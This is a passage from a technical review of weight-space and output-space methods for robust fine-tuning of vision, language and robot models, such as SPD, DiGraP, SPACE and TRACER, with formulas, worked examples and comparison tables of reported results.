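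1. Take an ordinary training step.
2. Project the result with the current radii and measure the loss on a separate validation batch.
3. Adjust the radii to lower that loss.
4. Project the result of step 1 again with the new radii.

The separate batch matters because the weights have just moved to fit the training batch, so using the loss on that batch to set the radius would tend to make the radius larger. But steps 2 and 3 amount to a second training loop inside the first, which makes TPGM slow.

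Tian, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning*, removed the inner loop. Their method, FTP, uses the next training batch to judge the current radius. The weights have not yet been updated on that batch, and training has to compute its gradient anyway. For one layer, the derivative of the loss with respect to the radius is

Σ_i g_i·(w̃_i − w0,i) / ‖w̃_i − w0,i‖₁,

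where i runs over the rows of the weight matrix, g_i is the gradient for a row, w̃_i is the row before projection, w0,i is its pre-trained value, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. A positive result means that moving further out would raise the loss, so the radius shrinks. A negative result makes it grow. For a single row with displacement (3, 4) and gradient (−2, −1), the derivative is −10/7, so the radius grows.

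FTP applies the new radius to the next set of weights instead of going back to recompute the last one, which assumes that the radii change slowly. It ran 35% faster on average than earlier projection methods. Learned radii can become so small that the network fails to learn the task, so FTP has a setting, κ, that weakens the shrinking. At κ = 0, a radius cannot shrink.

### Selective Projection Decay

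Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, returned to L2-SP and argued that its weakness is pulling on every layer at every step. Their method, Selective Projection Decay (SPD), decides for each layer and step whether to pull at all. It acts only when

g_t·(θ_{t−1} − θ0) > 0,

meaning that the current gradient g_t shows the loss rising as the layer moves further out. SPD then replaces the new weights θ̃_t with

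θ̃_t − λr_t(θ̃_t − θ0), where r_t = max(0, d_t − d_{t−1}) / d_t.

Here d_{t−1} and d_t are the layer's distances from θ0 before and after the step. If a step takes a layer from distance 4 to 5, then r_t = 0.2. With λ = 1, SPD brings the layer back to distance 4, so it acts as a projection onto a ball whose radius is the previous distance. With λ = 0.5 the layer ends at 4.5, and with λ = 2 it ends at 3, closer to θ0 than before the step.

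The two parts of the rule rarely apply together in plain gradient descent. If the loss rises as a layer moves outwards, a small enough step moves the layer inwards, which makes r_t zero. SPD therefore acts mainly when the optimizer moves a layer outwards despite the gradient. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, can do this because each of its steps includes part of the earlier ones (momentum).

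Tian and colleagues explain SPD's benefit by distance: the less the weights move, the better the OOD accuracy. They fine-tuned CLIP on the clip-art pictures in DomainNet at 12 values of λ, and the correlation between distance and OOD accuracy was −0.96. Their L2-SP runs do not fit this explanation. These three runs come from the same experiment:

| Method | Distance from θ0 | ID (%) | OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
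| No restraint | 0.59 | 79.91 | 41.34 |
| L2-SP, λ = 0.001 | 0.34 | 78.90 | 41.13 |
| SPD, λ = 1.5 | 0.34 | 80.67 | 45.27 |

L2-SP and SPD ended equally far from θ0, but only SPD improved OOD accuracy, so total distance cannot account for the difference. It must also matter which layers moved, or in which directions.

The clip-art result extends to other domains. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on each of DomainNet's six domains in turn, SPD raised average accuracy on the other five by 4 to 12 points each time. ID accuracy rose for five domains and fell by 1.9 points for Quickdraw, a collection of rough line drawings.

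They also compared SPD with its predecessors on two other tasks. One is CLIP on ImageNet, with V2, A, R and Sketch as OOD sets. The other is PASCAL-Context, where a model labels every pixel of a photograph. Its OOD versions have added fog, blur or noise, or altered brightness, and its scores measure the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

| Method | ImageNet, ID | ImageNet, OOD | PASCAL, ID | PASCAL, OOD |
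|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 83.66 | 45.95 | 66.03 | 44.00 |
| L2-SP | 83.44 | 46.06 | 73.47 | 56.70 |
| TPGM | – | – | 72.56 | 56.96 |
| FTP | 84.19 | 49.65 | 73.79 | 58.45 |
| SPD | 84.21 | 50.13 | 74.27 | 60.06 |

For plain fine-tuning on ImageNet, the paper reports an OOD average of 46.98, but its four scores average 45.95. SPD leads in every column, though it beats FTP on ImageNet by only half a point. L2-SP achieved almost nothing on ImageNet but accounts for 12.7 of SPD's 16.1-point gain in OOD accuracy on PASCAL-Context, so the case against it depends on the task. The ImageNet averages are not comparable with those in earlier sections. Zero-shot CLIP scores only 56.77% on ImageNet-R here, perhaps because it had to choose among all 1,000 classes instead of the 200 in that set.

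### DiGraP and the direction of the gradient

SPD corrects the weights after a step, whereas DiGraP, short for directional gradient projection, changes the gradient before it. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, treat fine-tuning as two goals, a low task loss and a short distance from θ0. The goals conflict when g·(θ − θ0) is negative, because following the task gradient would then take the layer further out. In that case, DiGraP removes a share ω of the outward part:

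g − ω[g·(θ − θ0) / ‖θ − θ0‖²](θ − θ0).

For the displacement (3, 4) and gradient (−2, −1), the inner product is −10, and the part of the gradient along the displacement is (−1.2, −1.6). Removing all of it (ω = 1) leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is perpendicular to the displacement, so a small step moves the weights around θ0 instead of away from it. With ω = 0.5, the gradient becomes (−1.4, −0.2), and the weights still move away from θ0, but more slowly.

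Full removal from the start would hold the weights near θ0 and prevent learning. DiGraP therefore starts with ω = 0 and learns a separate ω for each layer during training, so the user sets only the learning rate for ω.

DiGraP's condition is the opposite of SPD's. SPD pulls a layer back when the current gradient step points towards θ0, while DiGraP intervenes when the step points away from it. The pseudocode in the DiGraP paper reverses the inequality given in the text. Taken literally, it would block steps back towards θ0, which contradicts the method's purpose.

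The opposite conditions led to almost identical results on visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about pictures. Both groups fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a vision-language model from Google, on the VQAv2 question set with LoRA. They tested it on nine other sets, six of them variants of VQAv2. Both papers report the same baseline scores, so the two methods can share a table:

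| Method | ID (%) | Average of nine OOD sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.42 | 37.17 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.29 | 62.64 |
| WiSE-FT | 71.36 | 53.48 |
| FTP | 81.77 | 62.18 |
| SPD | 87.39 | 63.55 |
| DiGraP | 87.40 | 63.50 |

Plain fine-tuning raised OOD accuracy by 25 points here, so there was no overall loss of robustness to prevent. SPD and DiGraP added about one more point. WiSE-FT did badly because it averaged in a pre-trained model that was poor at the task. FTP learned the task less well even with κ = 0. But on the three OOD sets from other sources, it averaged 41.95%, compared with 37.77% for plain fine-tuning and 38.77% for DiGraP. A tight limit may therefore help with distant shifts while hurting accuracy closer to the training data.

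In image classification, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on DomainNet's photographs. DiGraP raised average accuracy on four other domains from 34.47% to 38.01%, while in-distribution accuracy was almost unchanged at 82.20%. Two older methods, FTP and TPGM, reached 37.62% and 36.86%, so they already achieved most of DiGraP's gain.

### Different limits for different parts of a robot model

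SPD uses the same λ for the whole network. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPS*, found this unsuitable for turning a vision-language model into a robot policy. Their models contain two image encoders, followed by a language model. One encoder, DINOv2, captures shape and depth, and the other, SigLIP, relates pictures to words. MAPS (module-wise proximity scheduling) applies SPD with a strength that declines through the network:

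λ_k = λ_max[1 − (k − 1)/(L − 1)],

where k is a layer's position and L is the number of layers. With five layers and λ_max = 0.5, the strengths are 0.5, 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. The first image layers stay closest to their pre-trained weights, and the last language layers move freely. New parts, such as the module that produces movements, have no pre-trained weights and train without restraint.

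The order comes from experiments that froze one part at a time. In the simulator SimplerEnv, a small policy called MiniVLA-OFT succeeded in 13.5% of ID trials and 8.9% of OOD trials after plain fine-tuning. Freezing the language model reduced success to almost zero, while freezing DINOv2 raised it to 30.5% ID and about 32% OOD. SPD with one λ reached 26.5% ID and 13.6% OOD, and MAPS reached 30.0% ID and 35.8% OOD. Freezing one encoder therefore gave most of the benefit in this case, but Huang and colleagues found that freezing the same part could help on one benchmark and hurt on another.

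These are the success rates, in per cent, for all the policies in their main comparisons on two simulated benchmarks and a real robot arm:

| Test and policy | ID, plain | ID, MAPS | OOD, plain | OOD, MAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv, MiniVLA-VQ | 44.0 | 42.5 | 32.9 | 34.4 |
| SimplerEnv, MiniVLA-OFT | 13.5 | 30.0 | 8.9 | 35.8 |
| SimplerEnv, OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0 | 23.0 | 8.7 | 17.1 |
| LIBERO, MiniVLA-VQ | 79.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 4.75 |
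| LIBERO, MiniVLA-OFT | 91.0 | 91.0 | 4.75 | 7.0 |
| LIBERO, VLA-Adapter | 83.0 | 88.0 | 2.5 | 4.75 |
| LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT | 92.0 | 90.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Real arm, MiniVLA-OFT | 40.0 | 72.5 | 25.0 | 52.5 |

OOD success rose in every row, but both of the very large gains belong to MiniVLA-OFT, whose ID success also rose steeply. For that policy, MAPS seems to have improved learning in general, not only robustness. On LIBERO, OOD success never exceeded 7%. The real arm had ten trials for each of four tasks. (The paper gives its baseline OOD average as 22.5% and the gain as 30 points, but the four task scores average 25.0%, which makes the gain 27.5.)

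MAPS restrains the image encoders and frees the language model, whereas Yadav and colleagues got their best results by moving the language model back toward its pre-trained weights and keeping the full update to the image encoder. The results probably differ because the experiments started from different kinds of model. Yadav and colleagues began with policies that already controlled robots, so the language model's pre-trained weights contained useful skills. The MAPS experiments began with a vision-language model that had never controlled a robot, so its language layers had to learn how. Which part of a model to restrain therefore depends on what its earlier training covered.

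### Restricting directions during training

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (RPSFT) restricts directions during training, whereas SPACE does so afterwards. RPSFT penalises the block of the update that connects W0's leading input and output directions. When there are several leading directions, changes in this block mix them with one another. The penalty does not apply to the two neighbouring blocks, which can tilt the leading directions towards the rest of the space.

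Singh (2026), in *AEGIS*, protects a model's internal activations instead of directions in W0. The aim is to teach a vision-language model robot movements without destroying its ability to answer questions. Before training, AEGIS runs 3,000 question-answering examples through the model and records the mean and variance of each layer's activations, which takes about five minutes. During training, it measures how far the activations have drifted from those records and computes the gradient of that drift, a. If the task gradient g and the drift gradient a have a negative inner product, a task step would increase the drift, so AEGIS replaces g with

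g − [(g·a)/(a·a)]a.

This is DiGraP's formula with ω = 1 and a different reference direction. It removes a share of the squared gradient equal to cos² of the angle between g and a. Singh reports that AEGIS removed only 0.62%, which corresponds to an angle of about 94.5°, so the two gradients were nearly orthogonal.

Unrestricted fine-tuning of PaliGemma2-3B doubled its loss on held-out questions within 300 steps. With AEGIS, accuracy on the OK-VQA question set was 60.23% after training, compared with 60.15% before, and the model learned the robot actions as quickly as it did without AEGIS. These results come from one model and show that it kept an old ability, but they don't measure robot performance in unfamiliar scenes. The drift measure also compares activations on robot scenes with activations on question-answering pictures, so it would register some drift even if the weights had not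 changed.

### Early and late projection compared

Bao and colleagues provide the most direct test of timing. On Qwen2.5-7B with the NuminaMath data, they compared SPACE's single projection at the end with three training-time versions of it and with RPSFT. One version penalises any change along W0's principal input directions. The other two apply SPACE's projection repeatedly, after every step or every 100 steps, and once more at the end. The table gives the change in each average, in points, relative to plain fine-tuning:

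| Method | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| RPSFT | +0.77 | +0.39 |
| Penalty on principal input directions | +0.06 | +1.73 |
| Projection after every step | +0.23 | +0.45 |
| Projection every 100 steps | +0.43 | +0.41 |
| One projection at the end (SPACE) | +2.85 | +2.26 |

SPACE's single late projection has the largest gain on both measures, and its lead in mathematics is clear. Its OOD lead over the penalty is less secure because it depends on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, where SPACE scored 42.03% and the penalty 37.50%. The penalty's average on the other five benchmarks is slightly higher. The penalty and RPSFT were tested at only one strength, λ = 1, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

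The models in the last three rows all finish with the same projection, so they end with no change along the principal input directions. Yet their OOD accuracy rose by 0.45, 0.41 and 2.26 points. If the gains came from restoring W0's response to those inputs, they should have been similar. SPACE's benefit must therefore depend on what remains in the other directions.

Bao and colleagues suggest that constraints during training may interfere with learning. Another possibility is that training compensates for them. Suppose a model computes w1x1 + w2x2, every training input is (1, 1), and the output needs to rise by 2. Ordinary gradient descent raises both weights by 1. Let the first weight be the protected direction:

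| Method | Change in weights | Change for (1, 1) | Change for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Projection after every step | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| One projection at the end | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

With repeated projection, the second weight compensates for the first. The model fits the training data just as well, but its response to the unfamiliar input (0, 1) changes twice as much. A late projection leaves no time to compensate, so it undoes part of the fit. That would help when the fit is harmful, as it may have been here, since training on NuminaMath solutions can lower scores even in mathematics.

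This explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, repeated projection should reach nearly the same training loss as plain fine-tuning, while SPACE should raise the loss, but Bao and colleagues do not report these losses. It also doesn't explain why the penalty gained 1.3 points more OOD than projection after every step, which is a stricter form of the same restraint. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since the experiments used only one model and one training set.

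Bao and colleagues also applied SPACE to the finished RPSFT model, which added 0.91 points ID and 2.18 OOD. They conclude that the two methods complement each other. Relative to plain fine-tuning, however, the combination gains 1.68 points ID and 2.57 OOD, while SPACE alone gains 2.85 and 2.26. Adding RPSFT to SPACE therefore lowered the ID (mathematics) score by over a point and raised the OOD score by about a third of a point.

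Tian and colleagues' ImageNet experiment allows a comparison between SPD, which limits distance during training, and WiSE-FT, which averages weights afterwards. SPD scored 84.21% ID and 50.13% OOD, while applying WiSE-FT to a plain fine-tuned model gave 80.94% and 55.80%. WiSE-FT was therefore nearly six points better OOD but about three points worse ID. A larger α would probably have shifted that balance, so the figures do not show which method is better at equal ID accuracy. Applying WiSE-FT to the SPD model gave 81.70% and 56.48%, better than WiSE-FT alone on both measures, so the two methods work well together, at least for CLIP.

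SPD and DiGraP, unlike WiSE-FT, work even when the pre-trained model is poor at the task, because they let the network learn the task before setting how much of each layer's movement to keep. SPACE could in principle work there too, since it keeps most directions of the update at full strength.

### Memory and tuning

SPD and DiGraP need a copy of θ0 throughout full fine-tuning. For a model with seven billion weights stored in 16 bits, that takes another 14 gigabytes. With LoRA, no extra copy is needed, because the added weights start with no effect on the model and the method can pull them towards zero. Projecting onto W0's subspace during training requires keeping the leading singular vectors of every matrix. SPACE needs the same vectors, but it can compute them for one matrix at a time, make the edit and discard them. AEGIS stores only a mean and variance for each activation, but it needs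 a second backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) at every step.

Late methods have a clearer advantage in tuning. To try another α in WiSE-FT or another energy threshold in SPACE, a user only has to edit and retest the model. Trying another λ in SPD requires another training run, and the best value varies. Tian and colleagues used 1 for DomainNet, 1.4 for ImageNet, 2.2 for PASCAL-Context and 0.5 for visual question answering. DiGraP is less sensitive to tuning. On visual question answering, its OOD average stayed between 62.8% and 63.5% as the learning rate for ω went from 0.01 to 100.

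Tian and colleagues chose λ for the last three of those tasks by accuracy on held-out ID data, which a user would normally have. In the clip-art experiment, ID accuracy was a weak guide because it varied by less than two points across the 12 values of λ, while OOD accuracy varied by more than four. Even so, λ = 1.7 gave the best ID accuracy and came within about half a point of the best OOD accuracy.

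## Do weights reveal what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs?

Weight-space methods need no examples of unfamiliar data. They might work without them because a small weight update limits how much a layer's output can change for every input, including untested ones. If a layer receives the input h, fine-tuning changes its output from W0h to (W0 + ΔW)h. The difference, ΔWh, has length at most ‖ΔW‖₂‖h‖, where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the update. Removing the update's action on chosen input directions, as SPACE does, gives a stronger guarantee for inputs that lie entirely in those directions, because the layer's response to them does not change.

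### From weight distance to stable features

FTP, which learns a distance limit for each layer during training, comes with a theoretical argument that builds on this identity. Tian and colleagues consider the difference between the fine-tuned and pre-trained features of an input x, D(x) = g(x) − g0(x). Suppose this difference changes slowly from one input to another:

‖D(x) − D(x′)‖ ≤ L_d‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

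Suppose the pre-trained features g0 obey the same kind of limit, with a constant L0. Since g = g0 + D, the triangle inequality gives

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (L0 + L_d)‖x − x′‖.

If x′ is a slightly foggy copy of the picture x and L_d is small, fine-tuning barely changes the limit on how far the fog can move the features.

For a single linear layer, L_d depends only on ΔW. Tian and colleagues measure the size of a vector by its largest coordinate, so L_d is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of ΔW. FTP's projection keeps L_d within a limit by shrinking every row whose sum exceeds that limit.

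In the earlier example, W0 has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and ΔW has the rows (0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4). This gives L0 = 3 and L_d = 0.8, and the largest row sum of the fine-tuned matrix is 3.8, exactly the limit. Capping L_d at 0.4 shrinks the rows of ΔW to (0.3, 0.1) and about (0.17, 0.23), which lowers the fine-tuned matrix's largest row sum to 3.4.

The argument is correct, but it only limits how far the features move, which doesn't guarantee that the model still classifies them correctly. The limit is also very loose for deep networks, because the limits of successive layers multiply, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. With 12 layers like the one in the example, the pre-trained features could move 3¹², or about 530,000, times as far as the input, and the fine-tuned features 3.4¹², or about 2.4 million, times as far. Neither limit helps much in predicting what the model will do with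 a real picture. The limit also grows with the distance between x and x′, so it is weakest for large shifts, such as from photographs to drawings.

The same theory applies to MARS-SP, the earlier method with a single radius for the whole network. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP ResNet-50 on DomainNet's photographs, MARS-SP averaged 28.19% accuracy on the other domains, compared with 34.18% for plain fine-tuning and 39.94% for FTP. The theory does not explain why FTP helped and MARS-SP did harm, because that depends on how far each layer may move, which has to be learned during training.

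### Which directions do real inputs use?

SPACE's guarantee is exact, but it helps little if unfamiliar inputs seldom use the directions it protects. The singular vectors of W0 do not show how often such inputs use those directions.

In the example, SPACE protects (1, 0). Suppose that real inputs hardly use this direction and that two typical ones are (0.1, 2) and (−0.1, 2). The pre-trained layer turns (0.1, 2) into (0.3, 2), so most of the output comes from the weaker direction. Removing different parts of ΔW then has these effects:

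| Part of ΔW removed | Squared norm of remaining update | Change in output for (0.1, 2) | Length of that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | (0.46, 0.83) | 0.95 |
| Action on (1, 0), as in SPACE | 0.20 | (0.40, 0.80) | 0.89 |
| Action on (0, 1) | 0.45 | (0.06, 0.03) | 0.07 |

SPACE removes 69% of the update's squared norm but only 6% of the change the update makes to the output. Protecting the weaker direction instead leaves a larger update that barely changes the model's behaviour.

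The same point holds in general. Let C be the average of hhᵀ over a set of inputs. The average squared change in the layer's output is

tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ),

while the squared Frobenius norm of the update is tr(ΔW ΔWᵀ), the same expression with C replaced by the identity matrix. Distance in weight space therefore measures the average change in the output only if inputs are spread evenly over all directions. In the example, C has 0.01 and 4 on its diagonal, so a change to the weights that act on (0, 1) matters 400 times as much as an equally large change to those that act on (1, 0).

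### Equal distances and different behaviour

Weights can also change a lot without affecting the model's behaviour. Wang, Gu and Huang (2026) point out in *VeFA* that reordering a network's hidden units changes the singular vectors but not the outputs, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Swapping the two rows of W0 in the example moves the matrix by 4.5, more than its norm of 3.2, and turns its leading output direction by 90°. Fine-tuning is unlikely to swap whole units, but the example shows that a large distance or rotation doesn't always mean forgetting.

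Weight changes of the same size can also have different effects, as in the two clip-art runs in the SPD experiments. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by moving CLIP's weights in ten random directions, always by 2% of their total norm. It derived the directions in four ways, based on the model's weights, features, class scores or overall function. Only the function-based changes consistently preserved OOD accuracy. The experiment shows that the size of a weight change is an unreliable guide to its effect, although random directions imitate fine-tuning poorly because fine-tuning follows gradients.

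### A projector built from activations

If the directions that inputs use matter more than the directions W0 amplifies, a projector should work better when it comes from recorded activations. Zhou and Xie (2026), in *Fora*, tested this by comparing the two kinds of projector in otherwise identical training runs. They wanted to teach a language model a new task without damaging one particular ability, such as translation. They build the activation-based projector as follows:

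1. Run 500 to 1,000 examples of the ability through the model. The examples need only inputs, such as sentences to translate, and no correct answers.
2. At each layer, record the activation h for every token and average hhᵀ to get C.
3. Take the 16 eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions where the recorded activations are largest, as the columns of a matrix Q.
4. Train an update of the form P_U M(I − QQᵀ), where M is a freely trainable matrix.

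The factor I − QQᵀ prevents the update from acting on the 16 directions in Q, and P_U prevents the update from changing W0's 100 leading output directions. The weight-based version keeps P_U but replaces Q with W0's first 100 right singular vectors. Unlike SPACE, both versions apply the restriction throughout training. The full Fora method also adds a small trainable adjustment to W0's weaker singular values, but this changed the results very little.

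Zhou and Xie used Qwen3-1.7B, which they first trained on 5,000 examples of English–Chinese translation or GSM8K mathematics to create a clear ability to protect. They then taught it a new task with 1,000 examples. One of the new tasks, COGS, asks the model to turn sentences into logical formulas. They measured translation by perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the correct translation less surprising. These are averages over five random seeds:

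| Protected ability | New task | Before | Plain fine-tuning | Weight-based projector | Activation-based projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (perplexity) | COGS | 4.35 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.39 |
| Translation (perplexity) | GSM8K | 4.35 | 4.40 | 4.42 | 4.35 |
| GSM8K (accuracy, %) | Translation | 49.70 | 47.43 | 47.05 | 48.84 |

Switching from weights to activations lowered perplexity by 0.47 and 0.07 in two settings and raised GSM8K accuracy by 1.79 points in the third. Scores on the new tasks changed little. COGS accuracy fell from 98.92% to 98.64%, GSM8K accuracy rose from 46.46% to 46.66%, and the score for newly learned translation fell from 0.395 to 0.390 on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight-based projector did slightly worse than no protection in all three settings. In the COGS and mathematics-retention experiments, the activation-based projector performed best on every seed,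 so those gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

Zhou and Xie's weight-based projector protects 100 directions and the other protects 16. This difference doesn't explain the result, since protecting fewer directions should preserve less, but it does limit what we can conclude about SPACE. SPACE protects the directions that hold half of a matrix's spectral energy. There are usually far more than 100 of these, so SPACE would probably protect many directions that the weight-based projector leaves free.

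It is also unclear how specific Q is to the protected ability. Zhou and Xie don't subtract the average activation before computing C, so the leading direction may just be that average, which could be similar for all kinds of text. Protecting four directions worked about as well as protecting 64, with GSM8K accuracies of 48.63% and 48.95%, which would make sense if a few dominant directions provided most of the protection. One test would be to protect translation with a Q built from mathematics. If that worked, it would weaken the claim that Q captures a particular ability, but it would help robustness, because any large collection of text could then help to protect inputs that nobody had anticipated. Zhou and Xie don't report this test, but they plan to include a comparison with random directions in a later version.

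The low-rank results give weaker support. After training on COGS with LoRA, perplexity was 4.54 both without a projector and with OPLoRA, which builds its projectors from weights. Fora's low-rank version and CorDA, which also uses activations, both reached 4.38. But DoRA also reached 4.38 without either kind of projector, with about twice as many trainable weights.

None of these experiments measures robustness to unfamiliar inputs. The sentences in the translation test resemble those used to build Q, so the experiments show that activations help when the user knows what to protect and has examples of it. A user with examples of the unfamiliar data could build a suitable Q, but much of the appeal of weight-space methods is that they don't need such examples. Zhou and Xie also leave open how well Q works when the examples come from a different domain.

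### Limiting the change in the outputs

Another approach is to penalise changes in what the model computes, without deciding which weights may move. Yuan and colleagues do this with simulated unfamiliar data. Their method, FRR-FT, makes an altered copy x̃ of each training image x, using random changes such as rotations and colour shifts, and trains on

loss(θ) + λ₁‖f(x̃) − f0(x̃)‖² + λ₂KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)),

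averaged over the images. Here f and f0 are the outputs of the fine-tuned and pre-trained models, and KL measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities. The λ₁ term keeps the model close to the pre-trained one on altered images, and the λ₂ term asks for similar predictions on the original and altered versions of an image.

They fine-tuned three versions of CLIP on ImageNet and compared FRR-FT with L2-SP, which penalises distance in weight space, and LDIFS, which penalises changes in the features of the training images. Each cell gives ImageNet accuracy and then average OOD accuracy, in per cent:

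| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.84 / 43.56 | 68.33 / 59.44 | 63.34 / 49.79 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.23 / 41.59 | 81.27 / 54.10 | 76.17 / 45.39 |
| L2-SP | 64.42 / 42.42 | 75.52 / 62.37 | 77.62 / 47.46 |
| LDIFS | 76.38 / 41.69 | 81.43 / 60.49 | 77.33 / 50.09 |
| FRR-FT | 76.92 / 46.29 | 83.28 / 63.04 | 78.98 / 52.17 |

FRR-FT has the highest ID and OOD accuracy for every model. On ViT-B/16, L2-SP came close to FRR-FT's OOD accuracy but lost nearly six points of ImageNet accuracy compared with plain fine-tuning. On ResNet-50, it lost almost 12 points, with a small OOD gain. A weaker penalty might have suited both models better, so some of FRR-FT's lead over L2-SP could come from how the penalty was tuned.

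Closeness to the pre-trained function may not account for the whole gain. On ViT-B/32, the consistency (λ₂) term alone, which makes no reference to the pre-trained model, raised OOD accuracy from 45.4% to 48.5%, almost half of the full improvement. The altered images may help on their own, and the L2-SP and LDIFS penalties do not use them.

Results on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs, support the same conclusion. At unfamiliar camera locations, zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 had an F1 score of only 11.0 (F1 penalizes both missed animals and false alarms). Plain fine-tuning raised the score to 22.3, and FRR-FT to 39.3. The zero-shot model did so poorly that staying close to it is unlikely to explain all of FRR-FT's gain.

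The main ImageNet comparison omits WiSE-FT. With ViT-B/16 and α = 0.5, WiSE-FT reaches 81.7% on ImageNet and averages 64.4% on the four OOD sets V2, R, A and Sketch, whose zero-shot average matches the one in the table. At α = 0.75, it reaches 82.6% on ImageNet and 61.2% on the OOD sets. FRR-FT beats the α = 0.75 model on both measures, but the α = 0.5 model has higher OOD accuracy than FRR-FT. This comparison is only approximate because the models come from different training runs.

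### Learning from a teacher

Self-distillation trains a model to match the outputs or features of a "teacher", often the pre-trained model itself. *TRACER* (Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear model to compare this with plain fine-tuning and L2-SP. The linear model keeps CLIP's text side fixed and fits one weight matrix on the image side to the new data.

Consider one principal direction of the training inputs, and let s be the sum of the inputs' squared components along it. According to their formulas, the trained matrix's response in that direction is a mixture of the pre-trained response and the response that best fits the new task. These are the shares of the pre-trained response when λ, the strength of the penalty, is 1:

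| Method | Pre-trained share if s > 0 | s = 9 | s = 1 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| L2-SP | λ/(s + λ) | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Self-distillation | λ/(1 + λ) | 50% | 50% | 100% |

L2-SP keeps less of the pre-trained weights in directions that the training data use heavily, whereas self-distillation keeps the same share in every direction the data use. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues describe L2-SP as blending every direction, but under their formula it leaves directions the data don't use (s = 0) unchanged, as the other two methods do.

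In this model, even plain fine-tuning does not harm the output on inputs at right angles to all the training data. Real networks lack this protection because the activations from over a million ImageNet pictures will span essentially every direction in a layer with at most a few thousand dimensions, so s is almost never exactly zero. In a network with several layers, as in Kumar and colleagues' example, changes to a later layer can also worsen the output even where the earlier features have not changed.

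A fixed teacher also keeps the model from fitting the new task as well as it could. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues' method, TRACER, instead uses a teacher whose weights are a running average of the model's weights since the start of training, with the earliest and latest counting most. An ordinary moving average soon gets close to the model's current weights and stops constraining it, but this one keeps the pre-trained weights in the mix. TRACER combines weight averaging, the idea behind WiSE-FT, with a constraint on features and outputs.

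These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over three seeds, with V2, R, A and Sketch as the OOD sets:

| Method | ImageNet (%) | OOD average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.33 | 59.46 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.83 | 57.08 |
| L2-SP | 82.87 | 57.34 |
| Self-distillation, fixed teacher | 82.07 | 59.55 |
| FLYP | 82.72 | 60.61 |
| Model Stock | 84.07 | 62.40 |
| CaRot | 83.16 | 64.03 |
| TRACER | 82.76 | 65.46 |

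Penalising changes in outputs gained 2.5 points OOD, while penalising changes in weights gained 0.3, which fits the theory. But part of TRACER's 8.4-point lead over plain fine-tuning comes from its loss, which matches pictures to text like the one CLIP used in pre-training, rather than from its teacher. FLYP changes only the loss and gains 3.5 points. CaRot, which uses an ordinary moving-average teacher, is only 1.4 points behind TRACER.

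TRACER is about a point better than WiSE-FT at α = 0.5 on both measures, though this again compares different training runs. This is a small gain for a method that must run during training and takes 38% longer per epoch than plain fine-tuning. TRACER's advantage over other training methods also depends on the network. With ObjectNet included in the average, it beat CaRot by 1.2 points on ViT-L/14 but by only 0.02 on ResNet-50.

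Asadollahzadeh and colleagues also compared the models' internal features before and after fine-tuning. TRACER kept the similarity above 0.97 in every layer, while plain fine-tuning changed the deeper layers more. They measured this on ImageNet's validation images, so it shows stability only on familiar inputs.

### A robot that remembered its tasks but lost its robustness

Stable performance on familiar inputs can be misleading. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) trained the robot policy π0 on four groups of ten simulated tasks, one task at a time within each group. To prevent forgetting, they drew half of every training batch from stored frames of earlier tasks, keeping 1,000 frames per task. After each new task, they tested the policy on the earlier ones, both under the original conditions and with changes to the background, lighting, camera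 position, object layout, instruction wording, robot's starting position or sensor noise.

The table gives the average fall in success rate, in percentage points, from when the robot first learned a task to its tests after later tasks. A negative number means that performance improved:

| Group of tasks | Original scenes | Altered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.6 | 40 |
| Object | −0.5 | 48 |
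| Goal | −1.7 | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −3.6 | 16 |

The policy forgot almost nothing in the original scenes, but in altered scenes its success on earlier tasks often fell to nearly zero after it trained on one or two more tasks. Success on earlier tasks fell less on LIBERO-10 but also ended close to zero, so it probably started lower. Andreassen and colleagues had seen a similar split in image classification, where mixing old pictures into training preserved accuracy on the old task but not effective robustness.

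For the Spatial and Object tasks, the few remaining successes tended to occur at the same points in training across types of alteration, with average correlations between types of 0.73 and 0.82 respectively. This suggests a common cause rather than separate problems with lighting, cameras and so on.

Ruiz and colleagues looked for that cause in the model's features. They trained linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a network's features, to predict the position of the robot's gripper or of the object it was handling. Probes trained on the original scenes worked well on those scenes but usually failed on altered ones, often doing worse than a constant guess. New probes trained on the altered scenes recovered much of the accuracy, but not all.

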